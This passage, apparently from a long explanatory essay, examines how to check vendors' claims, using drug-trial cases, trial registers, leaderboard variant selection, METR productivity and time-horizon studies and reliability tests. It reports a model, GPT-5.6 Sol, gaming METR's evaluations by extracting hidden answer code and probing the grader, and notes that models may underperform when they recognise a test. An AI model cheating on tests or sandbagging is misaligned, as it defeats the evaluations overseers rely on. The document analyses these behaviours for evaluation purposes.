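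The article left out three of the 20 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. Merck had stopped counting heart attacks a month before it stopped counting stomach problems, so the last month counted towards the drug's benefit but not its harm. The authors replied that they had fixed the earlier date in advance, and that three more cases made no material difference. The three cases did raise the ratio of heart attacks on Vioxx to those on the comparison drug only from about four to about five. But all three patients were at low risk of heart disease, and the article had reported no significant difference in heart attacks among such patients.

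The journal's editors published an expression of concern in December 2005, after lawyers suing Merck obtained an internal memorandum. The memorandum showed that at least two of the authors had known about the three heart attacks more than four months before publication. FDA had also received the figures and posted them on its website in February 2001, so doctors could have found the data missing from the article there.

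Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 because of a different trial, which compared it with a placebo in people who had had colon polyps. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events were about twice as common on Vioxx. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite the case as a warning to AI companies and write that Merck "purposely obscured concerning data" for five years. "Obscured" is a fair word, since a careful reader of the 2000 article could see a fourfold difference in heart attacks, but the article gave a reassuring explanation for it.

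Most of the trials of oseltamivir (Tamiflu), a flu drug made by Roche, were not published in full. Governments stockpiled the drug in the 2000s in case of a pandemic, and Britain spent £424 million, according to its National Audit Office. Governments wanted a drug that would keep people out of hospital, and the main evidence that oseltamivir did so was a 2003 article that pooled ten company trials, eight of which Roche had never published in full.

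Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, had also relied on that article. In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that Cochrane's reviewers had not seen the eight trials. The reviewers, led by Tom Jefferson, asked the article's authors for the data and were sent to Roche, which wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement. The reviewers refused and took the dispute to the BMJ, which campaigned with them for the clinical study reports. A company writes these documents, often thousands of pages long, to give regulators a trial's plan, methods and results. The European Medicines Agency gave the reviewers parts of the reports in 2011, and Roche released the rest in 2013.

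The resulting review, in April 2014, found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3, caused nausea and vomiting, and had no clear effect on hospital admissions. Dobson and colleagues, writing in the Lancet in 2015 with money that came from Roche, found fewer admissions with Tamiflu among patients with laboratory-confirmed flu. The Cochrane group had analysed everyone who entered the trials, which better matches how people take the drug in a pandemic, when few wait for a laboratory result. Both positions are reasonable, but governments had bought the drug years before anyone outside the company could debate them.

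In each case, the missing results came out because someone had power over the company, such as a prosecutor, a plaintiff's lawyer or a regulator that held the files, or because researchers pressed for them publicly for four years. A hospital committee has some power over the company before it signs a contract, but none after it has paid.

### Trial registers

The main remedy in medicine is to make companies register each trial before they know its results. The register entry gives the trial's start date, planned size and primary outcome. Anyone can later search the register by drug name, look for trials that never appeared in a journal, and check whether published articles report the same primary outcome as the entry.

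The United States opened its register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and the registration rate rose by 73 percent over five months in 2005. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required sponsors to post summary results, normally within a year of collecting the main data.

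DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in the Lancet in 2020 that of 4,209 trials whose results were due by law, 41 percent had posted them on time and 64 percent had posted them at all. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that FDA had left more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected, and attributed this to a lack of political will. They also noted that many journals that claim to require advance registration still publish trials that weren't registered in advance.

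They think these rules probably played a major role in the better reporting of newer antidepressants. But the lawsuits and bad publicity came at the same time, and they concede that reporting might have improved without the rules.

A summary on a register also has far less detail than a clinical study report, which is what the Cochrane group needed. In 2014 the European Medicines Agency adopted a policy of publishing the clinical reports that companies submit for new medicines. It suspended most of this work in 2018, during its move from London to Amsterdam, and restarted it in 2023. FDA does not usually publish the companies' reports, but it does publish its own reviewers' assessments of the drugs it approves, which is how Turner found the missing trials.

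AI has no equivalent of the FDA file. No agency holds a list, made before the results were known, of every test a developer has started on a model, so a buyer who suspects that some results are missing has nothing to check the published ones against.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Outsiders can sometimes see some of the results that developers don't report. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people type a question, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, uses the votes to calculate a score for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. Developers advertise their models' places on the resulting leaderboard.

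Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected samples of these contests between January and March 2025 and worked out who owned the anonymous models. They found 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. A developer could see how each variant scored, release whichever it liked, and leave the other scores unpublished.

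Suppose that Meta's 27 variants were all equally good, like the sepsis vendor's twenty versions, so that their scores differed only because of which users happened to vote. A single score has only a 2.3 percent chance of being more than two standard errors too high. The chance that at least one of 27 is that high is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 46 percent. The average error of the best one is

E[max] = ∫ x · 27 · φ(x) · Φ(x)²⁶ dx ≈ 2.0 standard errors,

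where φ is the normal curve and Φ(x) is the chance that one score falls below x. The formula adds up every possible top error x, weighted by the chance that one variant gets exactly that error and the other 26 get less.

The size of this effect in points depends on the number of votes. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which makes models that compete on the leaderboard, and they tested this by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four models from other developers ranked between them. The 95 percent intervals were roughly 21 points either way, so one standard error was a little under 11 points. At that precision, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 21 points too high on average. With a 21-point lead, users would prefer the model in about 53 of every 100 votes that aren't ties, which is hardly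 noticeable in use but enough to gain several places.

Cohere also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which it had considered releasing. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Their intervals overlap slightly, so luck may explain part of this gap as well.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that private testing was open to every developer under a policy that had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models that year. It also pointed out that the two copies' scores didn't really conflict, because their intervals overlapped. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, because a developer who may keep the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of noise.

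LMArena's objection to the paper's simulation is stronger. Singh and colleagues give the simulated advantage in different places as about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20, and these figures can hardly both describe the same simulation. LMArena adds that either figure depends on how much they assumed that variants differ, which they did not measure on the site. LMArena estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. The highest score among 50 equally good variants should be about 2.25 standard errors too high, so this estimate implies a standard error of about 5 points, half that in Cohere's experiment. More votes per model would account for the difference.

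LMArena also argues that the advantage disappears as new users vote on the released model. New votes do remove the part of the advantage that comes from luck, just as a fresh test of the sepsis vendor's best version would bring its score back to 80 percent. The argument is less convincing if the variants differ in style, because a developer with 27 tries can find the one that Arena's voters like best, and new votes will confirm that they like it. LMArena regards this as helping developers find their best model, but it puts a developer with one try at a disadvantage, and a buyer who wants accurate answers learns mainly that one of 27 variants was popular.

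The programmer Simon Willison thought the operators' first replies had skipped the most interesting point, that companies could submit dozens of models and quietly drop the low scorers. The unpublished scores would also help outsiders judge how well each company builds models, because they would show whether only one of 27 variants did well or all of them did.

The rule has changed little since. The site, now called Arena, updated its policy in April 2026, but developers may still test several unreleased variants, withdraw them, and receive the results privately. Arena marks a released model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after release. This addresses scores inflated by luck, but the policy does not adopt Singh and colleagues' first recommendation, to publish the score of every variant.

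Meta may have gone further on other tests. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If so, the scores did not all come from one model. A buyer can check for this by asking which version produced each score.

### What AI developers leave out

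It is harder to say how common selective reporting is across the industry. *GardenBench* (2026) repeats a widespread complaint that developers publish the benchmark results on which their models do well and leave out the rest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs of this by comparing models' estimated abilities on nine benchmarks that developers were thought to optimise for with their abilities on ten others. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers were optimising for benchmarks or choosing strategically which scores to report. With only nineteen benchmarks, the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect, but the complaint still needs better evidence than its proponents usually offer.

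A missing score can also have an innocent explanation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported no results for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 on the older benchmarks MMLU and MATH-500. The best models now score so high on these that the results barely distinguish them. Cost or marketing could equally explain a gap, and a reader can't tell which without asking the developer.

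Test scores are published far more often than the details behind them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5 percent of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outsider both reported on the same thing, the outsiders provided 16.6 percent of these settings and the developers provided none.

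For 98.2 percent of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had measured the same thing, their results differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold in about half of cases. Some of those gaps will come from legitimate differences in the harness, but nobody can tell which without the settings. Developers also announce benchmark gains without confidence intervals, according to *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), so readers can't tell whether a gain is larger than chance would produce.

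Several groups have proposed standards to fix this. One of the most specific is STREAM, a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under STREAM, a report should state, among other things, the number of questions, the exact model version, which safeguards were on, how testers tried to get the model's best performance, how human experts scored, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

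STREAM grades how well a developer describes a test, so a bad test with a thorough description would score well. It also lets the developer leave a detail out of the public report if the detail could help someone build a weapon, provided that the developer shows it to an independent body and includes that body's statement.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used the checklist to grade three system cards from spring 2025 that were chosen for being among the most detailed available. The report on OpenAI's o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one test, but 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. None of the three gave an example question, full details of how testers had drawn out the model's abilities,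 or a concrete result that would have proved the conclusion wrong.

All three graders helped write STREAM, and the companies published their reports before it existed, so low marks are not surprising. The graders did send their assessments to the companies for comment. The graders' examples are more persuasive than the totals because they show that the missing information changes the conclusion.

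OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, using a version in which the model picks one right answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model has to find all the right answers, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would conclude that o3 was no more dangerous than o1 in this respect.

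Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed a modest improvement. It left out the most important comparison, which was with human experts, since developers often treat performance below that of experts as a reason to rule out danger. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from the research literature and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favours the model.

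These reports cover models that are now several generations old, and newer system cards may do better on some criteria. But the 2026 findings on missing settings and confidence intervals suggest that the general problem remains.

### Documents to request

Buyers and release committees can ask developers for much of this directly. They should ask before signing the contract or deciding on release, and should request a signed statement that the list of tests is complete, which gives the buyer grounds to act if it later proves false. A developer may have good reasons to refuse a particular item, such as protecting patient privacy or keeping test questions from leaking. The buyer can then ask whether an independent evaluator has seen that item.

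It also helps to work out what information would be needed to check a given claim. For the claim that a model refuses 99 percent of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round its safeguards), *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists the jailbreaks, the rules the model had to follow, the grading rules and the model version. Developers typically withhold the jailbreaks and omit the grading rules.

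| Document | What to look for |
|---|---|
| A dated list of every test started on the product, including abandoned ones | Tests that appear in no paper, slide deck or system card |
| The plan for each test, with later changes and their dates | Endpoints or methods that changed after results came in |
| The full internal report of each test | Failures that the published summary leaves out |
| Results for each patient or task, including drop-outs and failed runs | Exclusions that favour the developer |
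| Harms as staff first recorded them, with the coding rules | Serious events under mild headings |
| Start and end dates for each outcome | Harms counted for a shorter time than benefits |
| Scores of every version tested, and the reason for choosing the final one | A best score that no fresh test has confirmed |
| For AI models, the exact version, harness, prompts, number of attempts and safeguards behind each score | Different versions or settings for different benchmarks |
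| Grading rules, sample questions, human scores and confidence intervals | Gains that chance or an easier format could explain |
| Reports to regulators and from outside evaluators, with redactions marked | Results that differ from the public ones, and whether the evaluator thinks the redactions matter |

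## Designing a test that could show the claim to be false

Even with all of the vendor's results, the committee may not know how well the sepsis program would work in its own hospital, so it may want a trial before it signs. The vendor will probably offer a six-month pilot in which every ward gets the program. Suppose that the death rate among sepsis patients falls from 20 percent to 17 percent and the nurses are pleased. The same could have happened with a program that raised alerts at random. Winter may have ended halfway through the pilot, or the hospital may have retrained its nurses for the launch. Staff who are looking for sepsis also diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if the program saves nobody.

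A good test is one that a useless program would probably fail. The pilot's good result is weak evidence because a useless program could easily have got it too.

### Control groups, randomisation and blinding

A control group gets the same care during the same months, but without the program. The season and the retraining affect both groups, so the committee can compare them.

Randomisation guards against comparing groups that differed from the start. If managers choose which wards get the program, they will tend to pick the well-run ones, whose patients would have done better anyway. Having a computer choose at random avoids this and tends to balance things that nobody thought to record. The hospital would probably have to randomise whole wards, because a nurse who gets an alert about one patient may also watch the patient in the next bed more closely. It would need a good number of wards,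 since with only two the result might reflect which one has the better night shift.

Blinding means that people don't know which group a patient is in, so their expectations can't affect the result. Nurses can't be blind to alerts they have to answer, but the doctors who decide afterwards which patients had sepsis can work from records with the alerts removed. Otherwise an alert might persuade them that a borderline patient had sepsis, and they would then count the alert as a correct detection.

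The narrower claim, that the program catches 80 percent of cases at least two hours before the antibiotic order, needs a different test. The hospital should run the program on live data and record the alerts without showing them to anyone on the wards. If a doctor saw an alert and ordered antibiotics ten minutes later, the case would fail the two-hour test even though the alert had prompted the treatment.

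In the 2000s, the British businessman James McCormick sold security forces in Iraq and elsewhere a "bomb detector" that any blinded test would have exposed. The device, called the ADE 651, was a plastic handgrip with a hinged aerial and no battery. McCormick claimed that the aerial would swing towards explosives, and guards used the device to check cars at Baghdad checkpoints. In blinded tests it did no better than chance, and in 2013 an English court sent McCormick to prison for fraud.

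Guards could easily have believed in the detector. An aerial on a loose hinge swings when the holder's hand tilts slightly, often without the holder noticing, so a guard who already suspected a car would tend to see the aerial point at it. And if one car in 10,000 carries a bomb, a detector that never reacts is right about the other 9,999. The checkpoints lacked a control, such as a set of cars with explosives hidden in half of them. Without one, guards would learn of a miss only when a bomb went off somewhere else, if at all.

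A proper test would have taken an afternoon. In each of 20 rounds, one person hides explosives in one of four identical boxes, chosen at random, and leaves before the operator comes in, so that nobody in the room knows the answer. An operator who is guessing will find the explosives about five times, and has only a 4 percent chance of finding them nine times or more. An operator with a working detector should find them close to 20 times.

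### What to settle before the results come in

The committee and the vendor should agree on the endpoint and the analysis in writing before the trial starts, and preferably publish them (preregistration). The plan should cover awkward cases, such as patients who move to another hospital before anyone can confirm sepsis. Agreeing in advance stops either side from picking a flattering outcome afterwards, and stops the vendor from blaming a bad result on a definition of sepsis it had already accepted.

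The sample has to be large enough for the trial to notice a real effect. A handy approximation for the number of patients needed in each of two groups is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. This gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. For a fall in deaths from 20 percent to 17, n is about 2,700 sepsis patients per group, and randomising by ward would push it higher. A single hospital would need years to find that many. It can test the detection claim much sooner. If the program really catches 80 percent of cases, about 150 cases give the same chance of showing that it beats the committee's 70 percent threshold.

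Someone also has to decide in advance when the trial ends. If the vendor checks the results five times during the trial and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of a false positive rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent. Trials in dangerous illnesses need early checks, and the investigators who halted the encainide and flecainide trial probably saved lives by checking early. The usual solution is to fix the number of checks and require much stronger evidence to stop at the early ones.

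Finally, the comparator should be the best alternative the hospital could use, properly set up. Nurses in many hospitals already calculate a warning score from pulse, temperature and breathing. If that score catches 78 percent of cases with no more false alarms, the program's 80 percent is little improvement. A drug company can make its product look better by giving the comparison group too low a dose of the rival drug. Even a comparator chosen honestly can leave a result hard to interpret. Merck's VIGOR trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen had protected the heart.

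In the 1990s, Parke-Davis, which sold the epilepsy drug Neurontin (gabapentin), ran a trial called STEPS (Study of Neurontin: Titrate to Efficacy, Profile of Safety) that lacked most of these protections. Its stated aim was to study the drug's efficacy and safety and patients' quality of life, but it had no control group, and everyone knew what the patients were taking. Seizures come and go, and people are more likely to join an epilepsy trial during a bad spell, so many of them would have improved on any treatment.

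STEPS made more sense as marketing. The company recruited 772 doctors as investigators, many with very little research experience, and trained them poorly. Its sales representatives helped collect and record patients' data. Krumholz, Egilman and Ross, who studied company documents released in a lawsuit, described it in 2011 as a seeding trial, a trial meant to get doctors used to prescribing a drug. The sepsis vendor's pilot has much the same design, with every ward using the program and nothing to compare it with.

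### How many cases it takes to show that a failure is rare

Some claims are about failures so rare that none would occur in an ordinary trial. Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises hospital patients' records and drafts clinical notes. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company claimed a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which are the same rate. A hallucination is a statement that the model has made up.

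Suppose a reviewer checks n summaries and finds no severe hallucination. If the true rate is p, and the summaries are independent of each other, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean run of 3,000 summaries shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, the company needs about 300,000 summaries without a single failure. If the reviewer does find failures, the number goes up:

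| Severe hallucinations found | Summaries needed for an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |

Even a product that meets the claim comfortably might not pass on the first attempt. If its true failure rate is 1 in 200,000, half the advertised limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of producing 300,000 summaries without a failure.

Someone also has to compare each summary with the patient's record. At five minutes each, checking 300,000 summaries would take one doctor more than twelve years of full-time work. A second AI model could do it faster, but if that model misses half of the severe errors, the test needs twice as many summaries. The claim also needs to specify whether the error rate is per summary or per statement. If a summary contains 50 statements, one error per 100,000 statements means one bad summary in 2,000.

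Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated Pieces under the state's law against deceptive trade practices and alleged that its figures were "likely inaccurate". At least four Texas hospitals had the software, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Paxton and Pieces settled in September 2024, in an agreement that Holland & Knight (2024) call the first of its kind. Pieces paid nothing but had to disclose such metrics clearly and conspicuously in future. It denied wrongdoing and, Healthcare Dive reports, stands by its error rate.

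The settlement did not establish the true rate, but a hospital didn't need to know it to reject the claim. It could have asked how many summaries the company had checked and who had checked them. If the company had checked only 10,000, the claim might still have been true, but the company could not have known that.

### Whether AI made programmers faster

Pieces' claim was about errors in a document, but developers also claim that their products save people time, which is harder to test because the time saved depends on how people use them. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked programmers to write a simple web server as fast as they could, and those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, were 56 percent faster. But few programmers spend their days on tasks like this, and the model's training data probably included many similar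 servers. Other studies counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, but AI can raise both without anyone getting more done.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describe a trial designed to avoid these problems. They recruited 16 developers, who listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. Only then did the researchers randomly decide, with equal odds, whether the developers could use AI on it, so AI had no influence on what counted as a task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each on average.

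| Who estimated the effect of allowing AI | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts, in advance | 38% less |
| The developers, before each task | 24% less |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
| The trial's measurement | 19% more |

The 95 percent interval ran from about 2 to 40 percent slower, according to a participant's essay on domenic.me. The size of the slowdown is quite uncertain, but the result is hard to reconcile with a 20 percent speedup. These developers had just spent weeks using the tools on their own code and were still wrong about the direction of the effect, so even a sincere testimonial from one of them could have been misleading.

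The trial had weaknesses too. The developers necessarily knew when they were using AI, and they reported their own times, although the researchers checked these against screen recordings. The tasks that allowed AI also turned out to be slightly harder. Simply comparing average times gave a slowdown of 34 percent, and the researchers reached 19 percent by adjusting for the developers' own estimates of difficulty. Other reasonable methods also showed a slowdown.

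Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. AI might have helped a lot in a small or unfamiliar project. The trial mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. It is still good evidence that programmers can misjudge their own speed, but not of how much today's models help them.

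METR ran a second trial in late 2025. It estimated that AI cut completion times for newly recruited developers by 4 percent, with an interval from a 15 percent decrease to a 9 percent increase (quoted in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*). By then, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that some had declined to take part, and that 30 to 50 percent of participants said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

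Randomisation can't correct for developers holding back tasks, because they do so before the tasks are randomised. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the other six. If the developer holds back the four, even a perfectly randomised trial will find no effect, although AI would have saved 20 percent of the total time across all ten.

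METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once, according to its announcement as quoted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. METR thinks its estimate is probably too low and that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026. But it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more, as quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

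### Whether AI helped novices in a laboratory

A trial can test a safety claim in the same way. AI models outperform experts on some written tests about laboratory work, which has led to worries that they could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in a real laboratory with harmless materials.

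Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus. All could use the internet, and 77 of them, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The primary endpoint was completing the three core tasks.

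An independent statistician did the randomisation, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The researchers registered the trial before it began and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. They lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, but they were still blinded, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group.

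Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but with only nine successes the 95 percent interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. It is evidence against much larger increases, such as a tenfold one, for these models and these users.

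The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, a ratio of about 2.1. That ratio lies inside the interval, so the trial did not rule out the effect it was designed to detect. The tasks had proved too hard. By the formula given earlier, detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent would take about 330 people per group, more than four times as many as took part.

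Some of the other results favoured AI. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 63 percent, a significant difference. But that comparison leaves out anyone who dropped out after randomisation, so the two groups may no longer be alike. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

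Citing this trial as proof that AI doesn't help novices therefore makes the common mistake of treating no evidence of harm as evidence of no harm. The trial doesn't establish the 1.4 figure as fact either. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, partly because models have improved since.

### When testers don't get the model's best performance

Another reason for caution is that the novices may not have got much help from the models. They had four hours of training in how to use them. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial measured how much help beginners got from AI, which is the right measure if the concern is beginners. It is weaker evidence about people who are good at using these models.

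A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers wrote poor instructions, gave it no tools or let it try only once. The second problem, known as under-elicitation, affects most tests of AI. For example, anyone who tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 games without OpenAI's preferred settings would have badly underestimated it.

A developer claiming that a model is effective has every reason to test it with the best settings. A developer claiming that a model can't do something dangerous has the opposite incentive, because a low score supports the claim and the developer can get one by not trying very hard. The model may also hold back if it recognises the test. A half-hearted test that finds no dangerous capability is therefore weak evidence of safety, like an underpowered drug trial that finds no side effects.

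Testers can ask for a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, which OpenAI gave METR for Sol. They can also spend substantial time and money improving the instructions and tools, and report how the score changed as they did so. If the score was still rising when the money ran out, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

How dangerous a model appears in a test depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds at a difficult attack 5 percent of the time looks nearly harmless if testers try each task once. But an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts, and needs only one to work, has a 92 percent chance of success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

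### One set of attempts, three results

Someone still has to decide what counts as a success after the model has finished its attempts. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half of the time. A task's length is the time people take to do it. METR works out how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer and finds the length at which the rate reaches 50 percent.

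When METR tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its early submissions to find out how METR would test the final one. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted attempts that involved cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
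|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, even though Sol's behavior was the same for all three. A developer who could choose the rule after the test could have advertised any of them.

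The best rule for scoring attempts in which Sol cheated depends on the claim being tested. A company that wants Sol to write software should count cheating as failure, since a program that passes its tests only by cheating is useless to the company. That rule could be too lenient for someone worried about what Sol can do, because Sol might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly, and finding a hole in a test is itself a worrying skill. Leaving the attempts out also loses information, since it removed all the data for several of the longest tasks.

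METR's standard rule has an advantage because METR chose it before seeing Sol's results. Even so, METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

METR is also running short of tasks that models can't do, which it needs to find the point where a model starts to fail. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), for which it added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom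 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tasks like this need human judges, so blinding is important again, because judges who know that a model did the work may mark it more harshly or more kindly.

### Right on average and right every time

A time horizon at 50 percent success is the length of task at which a model fails half the time, a failure rate few buyers could accept. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 percent success but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

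An average success rate also hides which kinds of task fail most often. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that its agents succeed at 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. When OpenAI divided its agents' work by type, the success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. A product that met its advertised average would still disappoint a buyer who mainly needed that kind of code.

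In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used such company data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He calculates that models reach 80 percent success on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, whereas benchmark-based estimates are 33 to 41 times as long. Some of that gap comes from how the tasks were measured. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure himself, and METR's task lengths are the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would not explain the whole gap, though, and a buyer has good reason to trust results from work like its own more than a benchmark.

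Repeating the same task shows whether a model's errors are consistent or random, which an average score can't show. Suppose two models each answer 92 percent of questions correctly. The first always gets the same 8 percent wrong, so its users can learn what to avoid. The second has an independent 8 percent chance of error each time it answers a question. If testers ask each question ten times, the first model will answer 92 percent of the questions correctly all ten times, while the second will do so for only about 43 percent (0.92¹⁰).

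Google DeepMind built a test along these lines, Humanity's First Exam, and released it in November 2026. It repeats easy questions, such as school arithmetic and simple logic puzzles, and gives credit only if the model is right every time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right every time on 92.4 percent of the groups of easy questions. When one correct answer was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3 and 100 percent. So most of the best model's failures were on questions it sometimes got right.

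How much a perfect score shows still depends on the number of tries. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a model that answers a question correctly ten times out of ten could have a true error rate as high as 26 percent on that question. A company that plans to let a model pay invoices unsupervised should repeat its own test cases many more times than that, and fail the model on any case it gets wrong even once. If a person will instead review several drafts and pick the best, one good draft in ten may be enough.

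## Having the result repeated by someone independent

A trial can follow all of this advice and still give the wrong answer because of chance, a mistake in the analysis or something unusual about the hospital that ran it. Someone who repeats the work may find the error, but which errors they can find depends on how much they repeat.

Re-analysis, which looks for errors in the calculation, is the kind of repetition that takes the fewest resources because it uses data the developer already has. The re-analysis of Study 329, the paroxetine trial, overturned the published conclusion without new patients. Researchers can also check their own work this way. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) is partly an audit of seven claims and assumptions behind its own results on language models. Only one remained strongly supported, and every failure was found without new data.

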